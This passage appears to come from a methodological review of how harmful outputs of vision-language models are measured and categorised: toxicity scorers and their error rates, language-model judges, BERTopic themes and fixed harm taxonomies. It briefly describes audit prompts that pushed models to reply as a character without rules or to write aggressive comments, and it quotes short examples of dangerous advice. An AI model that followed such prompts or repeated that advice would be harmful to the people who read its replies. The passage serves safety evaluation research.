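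where n is the number of scored outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled outputs that people found non-toxic and toxic. With the invented error rates, 38,128 scored outputs and 200 labelled ones, 10 of them toxic, the 95% interval around a true rate of 5% runs from about 1% to 9%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the labels, so scoring more outputs would hardly help. With 2,000 labelled outputs in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

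Other researchers have compared Perspective API directly with human judgments, and some of the results are poor. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which human coders marked political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The scorer's F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was at most 0.33 at any threshold. The scorer in the invented example has an F1 of 0.58. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since incivility is not quite the same as toxicity. But the result still matters for the audit by Erol and colleagues, because about half of the memes in it were political.

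### Explicit and implicit toxicity

Jin and colleagues distinguish implicit toxicity from explicit toxicity, such as signs with swear words. They call implicit toxicity single-implicit if the text or the image alone is enough to reveal it, as in a notice that bars Irish people, Black people and dogs. They call it dual-implicit if both are needed, as with the question about picking cotton.

Perspective API should do best on explicit toxicity, because the text it receives contains the swear words and slurs. It may still miss them in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

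In single-implicit toxicity, the text may contain the necessary information, but recognising the toxicity can take knowledge of metaphor, history or euphemism. Studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API systematically missed implicit hate speech that depends on background knowledge. A better text classifier could reduce these errors.

No text classifier can reliably detect dual-implicit toxicity, because it scores the words without the image. It gives "Right where they belong" the same score under the photograph of graduates as under the one of prisoners, so it either wrongly flags the graduates' caption or misses the insult to the prisoners. Adding a description of the image might help, but only if the description mentions the detail that makes the sentence cruel.

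A low toxicity score does not show that a model handled a meme well, because the reply may be a refusal, a good explanation, a bland description that misses the insult, or a polite stereotype. *REVAL* reports the refusal rate alongside the toxicity score for a similar reason, and the two measures can rank models differently. On pornographic images, for example, Phi-3-Vision had the best toxicity score, but GPT-4o refused most often.

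### Scores that take the input into account

Auditors also have to combine the scores of many outputs into one number per model. Wang and colleagues criticise two older measures. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among the replies to each input and averages these maximums. Toxicity probability is the share of inputs with at least one reply above the threshold. Both tend to rise with the number of replies, and neither accounts for how toxic the inputs were.

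The formula for their alternative, WInToRe, averages over many thresholds, but it has a simpler form. An output with a score of 0.62 is above 62 of 100 evenly spaced thresholds, so it contributes 0.62 to the average. With many evenly spaced thresholds, then,

WInToRe ≈ mean toxicity score of the inputs − mean toxicity score of the outputs.

This is why the measure does not depend on the number of replies or on a single threshold. Its weakness is that a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.6, though most readers would find nothing toxic in the first case. In the captioning test, CLIP-ViL had a lower toxicity probability than OFA because its captions crossed the threshold for fewer images, but its slightly higher average score gave it a worse WInToRe value (0.89 against 0.90).

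For captions, the subtraction also mixes two scales, because the input scores come from the image classifiers and the output scores come from Perspective API. A 0.9 for violence in a photograph and a 0.9 for rudeness in a sentence measure different things, so the difference between them has no clear meaning in itself. This does not affect comparisons between models that received the same images, because their input scores are the same.

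### Language models as judges

A language model can also score outputs if it receives a rubric, a set of written criteria. If the judge is a VLM, it can take the image into account as well. With StrongREJECT, a rubric for replies to forbidden requests, the judge records whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer was. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, in which refusal is 0 or 1 and the two ratings, originally from 1 to 5, are converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

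score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

This works poorly for VLMs, which often describe harmless pictures in convincing detail. A perfect description of a sleeping dog would get the maximum score of 1. *ELITE* therefore adds a toxicity rating. Its judge agreed with human labels better than earlier automatic methods did. One comparison, with StrongREJECT, used the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A judge can do well on this measure and still report the wrong rate of harm if its threshold is badly set.

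The wording of the rubric can considerably affect how often a judge agrees with people. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 236 replies from text models. The best judge agreed with people on 95.34% of the replies when the rubric was written for the individual prompt, compared with 87.29% for a general safety prompt. A meme audit that used prompt-specific rubrics might need a separate one for each of several thousand memes.

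*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rate toxicity from 0 to 1 and reports an average agreement of 0.85 with two experts, but that average covers only 50 replies and includes ratings of emotional awareness. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clarifying a rubric without human labels improves judgments. On text summaries, the judges agreed more with each other afterwards, but their agreement with experts barely changed (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Agreement among several judges therefore cannot replace checking them against people, just as agreement among three annotators could not validate Perspective API.

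Jin and colleagues decided against using models as judges because, they argue, the best models did too badly on dual-implicit toxicity to be qualified to judge it. They instead used multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable answer, two toxic ones and two that were misleading in other ways. Their argument is persuasive for the models they tested, but choosing an answer and judging someone else's are different tasks, and a rubric may help with the second. When the prompt began with dozens of toxic examples, many models chose the acceptable answer only about half as often. Auditors may therefore get better judgments by submitting toxic outputs to a judge one at a time than by submitting a long batch in one prompt.

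High agreement can also mislead when harm is rare. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a judge that labels every output harmless matches human labels 95% of the time. Audits that use a language model as the judge therefore need its sensitivity and specificity too, and can correct the measured rate with the same formula.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. The closure notice cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the shutdown makes benchmarks based on the service irreproducible, because nobody will be able to recover or verify the scores.

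Reproducing the scores was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, and the number of toxic ones fell from the published 21,744 to 11,676. Erol and colleagues took their unfinished sentences from this collection, so the number that count as toxic depends on when they were scored. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. In the ranking from least to most toxic, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its outputs had not changed.

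Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the evidence. Researchers can run a new scorer on the same texts and see where its scores differ. But the archive has no scores for a new VLM's replies. Anyone who repeats an older audit in 2027 will have to use another scorer, and a lower toxicity rate could then come from a safer model or a more lenient scorer. If the original auditors published their models' replies, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend, the new scorer can rate both the old and new replies.

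Hartmann and colleagues find no existing classifier that is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it uses the same notion of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, guard models (filters that can follow a written policy), let auditors define harm themselves, but the results depend on the exact wording of the policy. For new audits, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open models alongside them. Auditors who use a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions.

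## How flagged outputs are grouped into themes

Erol and colleagues sorted the 3,287 flagged replies by subject because a toxicity score does not show what a reply is about. A reply that calls a senator a liar and one that mocks a man in a wheelchair might both score 0.7, but a content policy may treat them very differently. The researchers first sorted the replies into topics with BERTopic, a program that finds groups of similar texts without being given a list of subjects. They then grouped the topics by hand into five themes.

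### From replies to topics

*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) first uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding that reflects its meaning. The embeddings of "Only a clown throws a party for half a bridge" and "That minister is a joke" should therefore be close together, even though the two sentences share almost no words.

The embedding represents only the text, so grouping, like the toxicity score, cannot recover a harm that depends on the image.

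Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and with that many, a text's nearest neighbour may be hardly closer than its farthest. For points with random coordinates between 0 and 1, squared distances typically differ from their average by 84% in two dimensions but only 5% in 500. The effect is weaker for embeddings because they aren't random, but it still makes groups harder to find. BERTopic therefore shortens the embeddings with UMAP, which links each text to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the texts in far fewer dimensions so that linked texts stay close together.

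Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, then finds dense clusters of points and makes each one a topic. It leaves isolated texts as outliers, which belong to no topic. Grootendorst expects this to improve the topics, because unrelated texts no longer dilute them. In an audit, though, the outliers may include the rarest harms, because the user sets a minimum size for a topic. If the minimum is ten and only six flagged replies encourage self-harm, HDBSCAN will leave those six as outliers or put them in a topic about something else. Auditors who care about rare harms therefore have to read the outliers as well.

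Grootendorst also acknowledges a weakness in BERTopic, which assumes that each text has only one topic. When the prompt made models answer both as themselves and as a character without rules, a reply could contain a polite comment, some captions and an insult, but BERTopic would assign the whole reply to one topic.

### The words that describe a topic

To describe a topic, BERTopic joins all its texts into one and looks for words that are common there and rare elsewhere. The weight of word t in topic c is

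W(t, c) = f(t, c) × ln(1 + A / f(t)).

Here f(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the topic, f(t) is the number of times it occurs across all topics, and A is the average number of words per topic. Grootendorst calls this class-based TF-IDF, after an older measure (term frequency–inverse document frequency) that weights words in single documents. The words with the highest weights become the topic's description.

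Suppose an audit produced three tiny topics of three replies each. The table leaves out filler words such as "the".

| Topic | Replies | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | meme mayor clown; meme mayor liar; meme bridge clown | mayor 3.41, clown 2.77, bridge 2.30, liar 2.30, meme 2.08 |
| 2 | meme mother kitchen; meme mother cleaner; meme wife kitchen | mother 3.41, kitchen 3.41, cleaner 2.30, wife 2.30, meme 2.08 |
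| 3 | meme naked clown; meme naked donkey; meme bottom donkey | naked 3.41, donkey 3.41, bottom 2.30, meme 2.08, clown 1.39 |

Each topic has nine words, so A is 9. "Mayor" occurs twice, both times in topic 1, so its weight is 2 × ln(1 + 9/2) = 3.41. "Meme" is the most frequent word in topic 1, with three occurrences, but it has the lowest weight in the topic, 3 × ln(1 + 9/9) = 2.08, because it occurs nine times overall. "Clown" also occurs twice in topic 1, but it has a lower weight than "mayor" because it occurs in topic 3 as well.

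The formula can also favour words that appear by chance. If 3,287 replies of 30 words each form 64 topics, the average topic has about 51 replies, or 1,500 words. A word that occurs only once in the whole collection has a weight of ln(1 + 1,500) = 7.3 in its topic, while a word that occurs ten times in the topic and 1,500 times overall has a weight of only 10 × ln 2 = 6.9. This may be why "cucumber", "wart" and "1947" are among the characteristic words that Erol and colleagues published.

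### Coherence and the choice of 64 topics

BERTopic can reduce the topics to any number the user wants by repeatedly merging the least common topic with the one most similar to it. Erol and colleagues tried 25 numbers, from 4 to 100 in steps of 4, and chose 64 because it gave the highest coherence.

Coherence measures how strongly a topic's top words tend to occur together. A common version is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If p(a) is the share of texts that contain word a, and p(a, b) the share that contain both a and b, then

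NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−ln p(a, b)).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies contain "mayor", 40 contain "bridge" and 20 contain both. By chance, we would expect two replies to contain both. The NPMI is ln(0.02 / 0.002) / (−ln 0.02) = 2.30 / 3.91 = 0.59. NPMI is 0 when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they never occur apart. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over pairs of its top words.

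*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, C_V. C_V gives each top word a list of its NPMI values with all the top words, based on how often the words appear together within a window of typically 110 words. It then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely each word's list resembles the topic's combined list.

Neither version of the coherence score measures harm. A topic of racist stereotypes can be as coherent as a topic about car repairs. A topic that mixes fair criticism of a politician with threats against him can also score well, because the same names and offices occur together in both.

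Coherence scores don't reliably predict which topics people find coherent either. Prouteau and colleagues compared six topic models on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. They showed philosophy students four of a topic's top words and one intruder, and asked them to find the intruder. This is easy if the four words clearly belong together, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Students did best with BERTopic, finding the intruder in 90% of the tasks, although its C_V coherence was the second lowest. They did worst, at 69%, with Top2Vec, another program that groups embeddings, which had the highest coherence.

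The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the number of topics with the highest coherence is the best one, because those topics were harder for people to make sense of. BERTopic's coherence rose from 0.52 with 10 topics to 0.58 with 25 and 0.62 with 54. But the students found every intruder with 10 topics and only 82% of them with 54. The topics also shared more of their top words as their number grew.

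Findings from philosophy articles may not apply to insults about memes, and Prouteau and colleagues consider their own evidence on the number of topics too weak for firm conclusions. They recommend choosing the number to suit the purpose of the research. A few topics may be enough for an overview of what models produce, while a search for a narrow kind of harm may need many.

Older work also found that coherence matches human judgment imperfectly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019), coherence explained 38% to 49% of the variance in how well people and topic models agreed about which topic a word belonged to. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) found that human judgments of topics differed from automated scores. Grootendorst cites this finding and calls coherence a proxy for what is "essentially a subjective evaluation".

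### Whether a second run would find the same topics

UMAP makes random choices, so two runs on the same replies can give different topics. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) attributes the variation in BERTopic to UMAP and HDBSCAN. Counting the words afterwards adds no variation, because the same group of replies always gets the same top words.

A program can repeat its random choices if it starts from the same number, called a seed. *ibUMAP* (2026) tested five versions of UMAP on dozens of datasets, running each version five times per dataset. Without a fixed seed, no version gave five identical results on any dataset. With a fixed seed, four versions gave identical results on every dataset, and the fifth did so on all but one. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but a different seed might still produce different topics.

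Small changes in the positions of texts need not change the topics. The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two groupings are by looking at pairs of texts. If n₁ pairs are in the same group in the first run, n₂ in the second and n₁₂ in both, and there are N pairs in all, then

ARI = (n₁₂ − E) / [(n₁ + n₂)/2 − E], where E = n₁n₂ / N.

E is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. Suppose the first run divides six replies into two groups of three, and the second moves one reply to the other group. The first run has 6 pairs in the same group, the second has 7, and they share 4 of the 15 possible pairs. E is 2.8, and the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical groupings have an index of 1, so moving one of the six replies lowers the index from 1 to 0.32.

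*TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard implementations often reach only about 0.72 between runs. The paper proposes a rival method, so the figure needs confirmation from researchers who have no alternative to promote. *S³* (2024) also describes BERTopic as widely known to be sensitive to the choice of settings.

Erol and colleagues present one set of 64 topics. A single result cannot show whether the topics are typical of the model or specific to one seed, as *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) points out in its study of LDA, an older topic model. The study also found that LDA was generally more consistent across runs than accurate, so agreement between runs would not prove that the topics are right.

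Broad themes probably change less between runs than topics do, because a reply that moves from one topic about Joe Biden to another still counts as political. Auditors could run the grouping with twenty random seeds and report how often each theme appears. A political theme would probably appear every time, but a theme that depends on a few small topics might not.

### Five themes from 64 topics

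OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted a label for each of the 64 topics. Two annotators then read five replies per topic, and a third settled their disagreements. This produced five themes: political discourse and criticism, racism and social issues, cultural and social critique, offensive and explicit content, and misinterpretation and humour.

Five replies per topic make 320, about 10% of the flagged replies. If a fifth of the replies in a topic were about something else, a random sample of five would include none of those 33% of the time. A larger sample would have been feasible, since one person spending 20 seconds per reply could read all 3,287 in about 18 hours.

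It is also unclear which replies were grouped. The appendix describes them as having "Toxicity and Insults scores greater than 0.5", which could mean that a reply had to score above 0.5 on both attributes or on at least one. If it needed both, sexual or obscene replies that insulted nobody were excluded before grouping, and the explicit theme looks smaller than it should.

The published topic table assigns each topic to a theme. A recount finds 62 rows instead of 64.

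| Theme | Topics | Share of topics | Example, with some of its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political discourse and criticism | 26 | 42% | Political Dishonesty: liar, rebuttal, candidate |
| Racism and social issues | 8 | 13% | Racism and Police Misconduct: cop, systemic, racism |
| Offensive and explicit content | 6 | 10% | Low Intelligence and Insults: diaper, lack, intelligence |
| Cultural and social critique | 5 | 8% | Violence and Feminism: kill, feminist, uniform |
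| Misinterpretation and humour | 5 | 8% | Double Entendres and Humor: phrase, unexpected, juxtaposition |
| Uncategorized | 12 | 19% | School and Life Comparisons: school, cancer, mop |

Almost a fifth of the topics fit none of the five themes. Some seem to be leftovers, such as a topic with the words "story", "kart" and "seatbelt". Others may matter a great deal, such as "Health and Disability Insensitivity" and "Stereotypical Criminal Depictions", which the annotators left uncategorized. Anyone who reads only the list of themes will therefore not learn that models may have mocked disabled people.

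The boundaries between the themes are also doubtful. The misinterpretation and humour theme includes "Playful and Offensive Political Humor", "Democratic Processes and Humor" and "Political Figures and Ridicule", whose words include "congress", "deranged" and the names of two members of Congress. "Aggressive Political Persona" is uncategorized. Moving these four topics to the political theme would raise it to 30 topics and leave the humour theme with two, one of them labelled "Economic Frustrations".

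Two other topics, "Conservative Political Posts" and "Repeated Conservative Political Posts", have the same six words, followed by blanks. The blanks suggest that the replies in these topics contained no other words for BERTopic to count. If so, each topic may consist of one short reply that a model gave many times with little variation. HDBSCAN groups points that lie close together, as near-identical replies do, so repetition alone may have created both topics.

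Some topics may reflect the wording of the prompts more than the harm. One prompt asked which extremist "persona" would "spread" a political "perspective" and told the model to "aggressively generate responses". The topic "Aggressive Political Persona" includes the words "persona", "spread", "generate", "perspective" and "aggressive". Another prompt asked for "alternative captions" and an "aggressive comment", and the words "alternative", "caption" and "aggressive" all occur in two further topics. A model explaining a joke would naturally use the words "humor" and "juxtaposition", so the humour theme may consist partly of explanations that the scorer flagged for quoting something offensive.

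Auditors could check for this by counting how many replies in each topic came from each kind of prompt. If nearly all replies in a topic came from one prompt, the label should include that fact. Auditors could also remove the wording of the prompts from the replies before grouping them.

A drafted label can make a topic look more coherent than it is. GPT-4o had to label even the keywords "chemical, nail, removing, deal, play, mild, exaggeration", and it produced "Chemical Effects and Societal Impact". Annotators who see such a label first may look for replies that fit it. They could write their own labels before seeing the draft, and the auditors could report how often their labels agreed with GPT-4o's.

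The themes describe only the toxic replies of the five open models from the first version of the audit. The toxic replies of the closed models in the journal version may have different themes.

### Topic counts and shares of replies

Politics accounts for 26 of the 62 topics in the table, or 42%, but its share of the toxic replies could be much lower or higher because the table does not give the number of replies in each topic. If the political topics averaged 30 replies each and the other 36 averaged 70, politics would account for 780 of 3,300 replies, or 24%. If the political topics averaged 90 and the others 26, it would account for 2,340 of 3,276, or 71%. Both cases fit the published table and come close to the actual total of 3,287 replies.

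The number of topics in a theme depends partly on how varied its vocabulary is. Political replies mention many people, and replies that share a name can form a separate topic. Biden, Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Nancy Pelosi and Vladimir Putin all appear in the topic words. Sexual insults may repeat the same few words, so that hundreds of them fit into one topic.

Even a correct share would partly reflect the inputs. Almost half of the memes were political, so a model that insulted every meme equally often would produce about half of its insults in reply to political ones. Politics makes up 26 of the 50 topics with a theme (52%), about what one would expect from the choice of memes alone.

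A better test would compare the flagged replies with the rest. Suppose 50% of all replies to the memes were about politics, but 70% of the toxic ones were. Political replies would then be toxic 2.3 times as often as others. If only 50% of the toxic replies were about politics, the political theme would only reflect the input. Erol and colleagues could make this comparison by sorting a sample of the other 34,841 replies into the same themes.

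### Clusters of images and videos

Researchers have also derived categories of harm from generated images. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) took 4,047 prompts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Lexica, a gallery of generated images. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion, without its safety filter, to make three images per prompt. An existing detector flagged 4,840 of the 12,141 images as unsafe. In *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?*, Koltermann (2023) quotes Qu as saying that the team worked from the images because researchers had no universal definition of an unsafe image.

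Qu and colleagues grouped the embeddings of the flagged images with k-means. The user chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This reduces the distortion,

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of image i and μᵢ is the centre of its group.

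The lowest possible distortion falls as the number of groups, k, grows, so k can't be chosen by minimizing distortion. The elbow method instead picks the k after which adding groups reduces distortion only slightly. For the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, the distortion is 65 with one group, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four, so the elbow is at two. Real curves often bend more gently, and people can disagree about where the elbow is. Qu and colleagues tried 2 to 50 groups and chose 16.

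The researchers then used thematic coding, a method from social science. Two of them described the ten images nearest the centre of each group in short phrases, agreed on a common list of phrases (a codebook) and used it to code the 160 images again. Their agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for any number of people. The researchers combined the phrases into five unsafe categories (sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political) and one category of safe miscellaneous images.

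Images near the centre of a group are its most typical, so they make the group easy to name. But they show little about the unusual images at its edge, which k-means includes because it assigns every image to a group. The categories were harder to apply beyond these central examples. When three of the researchers labelled 800 randomly chosen images, the kappa for their agreement was only 0.49.

The categories also depend on the prompts. Qu and colleagues searched Lexica with 34 keywords from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, on subjects such as hate, violence and sex, so hateful, violent and sexual images were to be expected. The "disturbing" category is more informative because it seems to depend less on the search terms.

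In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to 2,112 generated videos. They averaged the embeddings of each video's frames, which keeps what the video shows but ignores the order of events. K-means with the elbow method gave 23 clusters, and three of the researchers described ten videos from each. Their agreement was moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.56, and rose to 0.94 after they discussed and revised the descriptions. The higher figure reflects a view they reached together, so three other people might have settled on different descriptions.

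Pang and colleagues, however, tested their categories on outsiders. They recruited 403 people online, who each judged 30 videos and could propose new categories. These judgments confirmed 937 of the 2,112 videos (44%) as unsafe, and no new category got enough support. Erol and colleagues could test their five themes in the same way, by asking people who had not seen the topics to sort some of the flagged replies.

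The video study also shows how poorly the number of clusters predicts the amount of content.

| Category | Clusters | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted or weird | 6 | 590 |
| Terrifying | 5 | 579 |
| Pornographic | 3 | 445 |
| Violent or bloody | 4 | 204 |
| Political | 2 | 39 |

The violent category has more clusters than the pornographic one but fewer than half as many videos. The category counts add up to 1,857 videos, about twice the 937 confirmed ones, presumably because many videos belong to more than one category. Some clusters also belong to more than one category, such as a cluster of broken, bloody faces that counts as distorted, terrifying and violent. By contrast, Erol and colleagues gave each topic a single theme, so "Political Competence and Racism" counts only as political.

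Politics has the most topics of any theme in the meme audit but is the smallest category in the video study by any count. Pang and colleagues took their prompts from collections covering many kinds of unsafe content, including the one by Qu and colleagues, so the inputs probably explain much of the difference.

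## How themes found in outputs compare with fixed lists of harms

Auditors can also write the list of categories, called a taxonomy, before they look at any output. They base it on law, a platform's policy or expert judgement, and then sort the outputs into it. An auditor who starts with a taxonomy will probably include self-harm even if no model ever encourages it, but may not think to include distorted faces, which Pang and colleagues found in many generated videos.

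### Lists for images

Auditors can easily take a fixed list of harms from a platform's own rules. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers on 11 categories from OpenAI's April 2022 content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam.

Some of these categories suit OpenAI's service better than they suit an audit. "Political" covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and "health" covers the treatment and prevention of disease, so a picture of a vaccination could count as unsafe. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep a new image generator away from both subjects, but pictures of them aren't necessarily harmful. In the finished dataset, 487 images count as unsafe because they are political and only 160 because they are hateful.

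The categories also broadened when Qu and colleagues applied them. They asked a language model for examples of each category and used these as search terms for images. The model's examples of self-harm included nail-biting and tongue-splitting. Three of the researchers then labelled the resulting images using the category definitions, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47).

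*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses two lists of categories for its image filter. One has a "safe" category and nine kinds of harm: hate, violence, sexual content, crime, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, disasters and emergencies, and politics. The other has 15 categories, including "normal", and is more specific about what a picture shows, with separate categories for alcohol and identity cards. For the ten-category dataset, the researchers kept a harmful image only if four VLMs all agreed it fitted its category. This removes doubtful cases, so the categories probably look easier to apply in the dataset than they would be on a real platform.

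*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories: sexual, violent, political and disturbing. It cites *Unsafe Diffusion*, which found these four and a fifth, hateful, by clustering generated images. Categories that one team discovers can therefore become another team's fixed list, in this case without the hateful category.

PromptGuard adds a soft prompt, a trained set of numbers, to each request so that the image generator produces something safer. Yuan and colleagues trained one soft prompt for each category and then joined them, because very different kinds of content might have pulled a single prompt in conflicting directions. With separate soft prompts, they could also add self-harm later without retraining the rest. But each new category needs its own training data, which is a practical reason to keep the list of categories short.

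A long list does not necessarily cover more. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) started from 20 categories, but many are single words that also appear in OpenAI's 2022 policy. Suffering and humiliation, for example, are separate categories among the 20, though OpenAI mentions both in its definition of violence. The 20 categories leave out politics, deception, health and spam.

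Poppi and colleagues expanded the list to 28 categories using 578 harmful concepts that another team had published. They embedded the concepts, clustered them into 30 groups and selected the eight farthest from the existing categories. With help from ChatGPT, they named the new categories discrimination, extremist ideologies, slurs, body shaming, mental health issues, shocking, vulgar humour and substance abuse.

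Substance abuse is an odd addition, because drug use was already on the list. Averaging the distance to all the existing categories may explain it. Suppose a group of concepts has a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.1 from "drug use" and 0.8 from each of the other 19 categories. Its average distance is (0.1 + 19 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.77, so it looks newer than a group at 0.6 from all 20, although it nearly duplicates an existing category. Using the distance to the nearest category would avoid this, because the first group would be at 0.1 and the second at 0.6.

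### The MLCommons hazards

MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, launched AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, in December 2024 (AIwire, 2024). *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 12 hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are contextual, meaning an operator can leave them out where they are harmless.

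Most of the definitions depend on what a reply does rather than on its subject. A reply may describe a violent crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse one. Defamation must be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Hate means demeaning or dehumanising people for sensitive personal characteristics, so insults about someone's profession, political affiliation or criminal history are acceptable.

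Under the rule for specialised advice, advice on health, law, money or elections is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, and annotators do not judge whether it is correct. A reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine could therefore pass if it adds "ask your doctor".

Fixed lists also change. According to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, an earlier version had 13 hazards, of which the test covered only seven. MLCommons has kept the later list of 12 and applies it in a draft test of jailbreaks that combine text and images. MLCommons leaves out bias, which takes a longer context or repeated interactions to detect. For example, a VLM that always calls men in white coats doctors and women in white coats nurses might never write a sentence that is unacceptable on its own.

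Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model from April 2025, has 14 categories, which are nearly the same 12 plus elections and code interpreter abuse.

### Which themes match the lists

The table compares the lists with the five themes that Erol and colleagues formed from flagged replies, and with three harms outside those themes. Categories are matched by name and definition, and a dash means there is no counterpart. The SafeVision column uses the ten-category list.

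| Theme or harm | UnsafeBench | SafeVision | ShieldCLIP | PromptGuard | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political discourse and criticism | Political | Political | – | Political | Defamation, in part |
| Racism and social issues | Hate | Hate | Hate, discrimination, slurs | – | Hate |
| Cultural and social critique | – | – | – | – | – |
| Offensive and explicit content | Sexual, shocking, harassment | Sexual | Sexual, nudity, obscene gestures | Sexual | Sexual content |
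| Misinterpretation and humour | – | – | Vulgar humour, in part | – | – |
| Self-harm (not a theme) | Self-harm | Self-harm | Suicide, harm | Added later | Suicide and self-harm |
| Health, legal or financial advice (not a theme) | – | – | – | – | Specialised advice |
| Privacy (not a theme) | – | – | – | – | Privacy |

Cultural critique has no counterpart on these lists because they include criticism of a culture only when it becomes another harm, such as hatred of a group.

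Humour is a manner of speaking and politics is a subject, so neither is a harm in itself. A joke can be racist or kind. A threat against a minister, the caption about the clown and a neutral summary of an election are all political. BERTopic mixed up manner, subject and harm because it groups replies by meaning.

Fixed lists also mistakenly include subjects among the harms. Three of the five lists include politics, and the list of ten in *SAFEVISION* includes disasters. Auditors could avoid this by recording the subject, manner and harm separately. They would then label the clown caption "politics, joke, insult", and a newspaper could allow it without also allowing threats against politicians.

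### Why self-harm, advice and privacy are missing

Erol and colleagues began their search for themes with a fixed list, six attributes from Perspective API. None of the six covers self-harm, bad advice or personal data. Text of these kinds can be harmful without being rude, as with a home address or friendly advice such as "Skip dinner for a week and you'll like the mirror again" or "You can stop the antibiotics as soon as you feel better".

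The threat attribute does not cover encouragement of self-harm, because it is about an intention to injure somebody else. A reply that called a user worthless and told him to kill himself would probably score high for toxicity, but BERTopic might put it in a topic about insults.

If 100 of the 38,128 replies had contained dangerous advice and the scorer had flagged 2% of them, only two would have reached BERTopic. At that rate, with a minimum topic size of ten, a topic would have required about 500 such replies.

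The inputs also partly explain why some themes are missing. A model asked to finish a hostile sentence about a senator is unlikely to recommend a medicine or reveal a password, so the absence of these themes is not evidence that the five models were safe in those areas. To get that evidence, an auditor needs prompts about health, self-harm and private people, and a scorer with definitions of those harms.

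### One joke under three lists

An image system might draw a mayor praying beside his half-finished bridge and add the caption "What do you expect from a man whose religion thinks prayers pour concrete?"

Under the MLCommons definitions, the caption is hate, because it demeans the mayor for his religion.

The cartoon fits three categories in *UnsafeBench* because it mocks an individual (harassment), uses a negative stereotype (hate) and shows a politician (political). Qu and colleagues gave each unsafe image only its predominant category. An annotator could reasonably choose harassment because the joke is aimed at one man.

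PromptGuard has no category for hate or harassment. The cartoon is not sexual, violent or disturbing, so the only label left is political.

If 30 of 1,000 outputs were cartoons like this one and the rest were harmless, an auditor would report a hate rate of 3% with the MLCommons list and 0% with each of the others. An output can also count as harmful under one list but not another. If the caption mocked the mayor's party instead of his religion, it would be acceptable under the MLCommons definition of hate, but the cartoon would still be harassment in *UnsafeBench* and political in PromptGuard.

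Allowing several labels removes the forced choice between categories. Poppi and colleagues, for example, assign the concept of rape to the sexual, violence and abuse categories. The category shares then add up to more than 100%. MLCommons avoids the forced choice by having annotators decide only whether a reply is unacceptable in any category, not which one. This is enough to calculate an overall rate of harm, but it does not show what kind of harm the replies contain.

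### What a fixed list is good for

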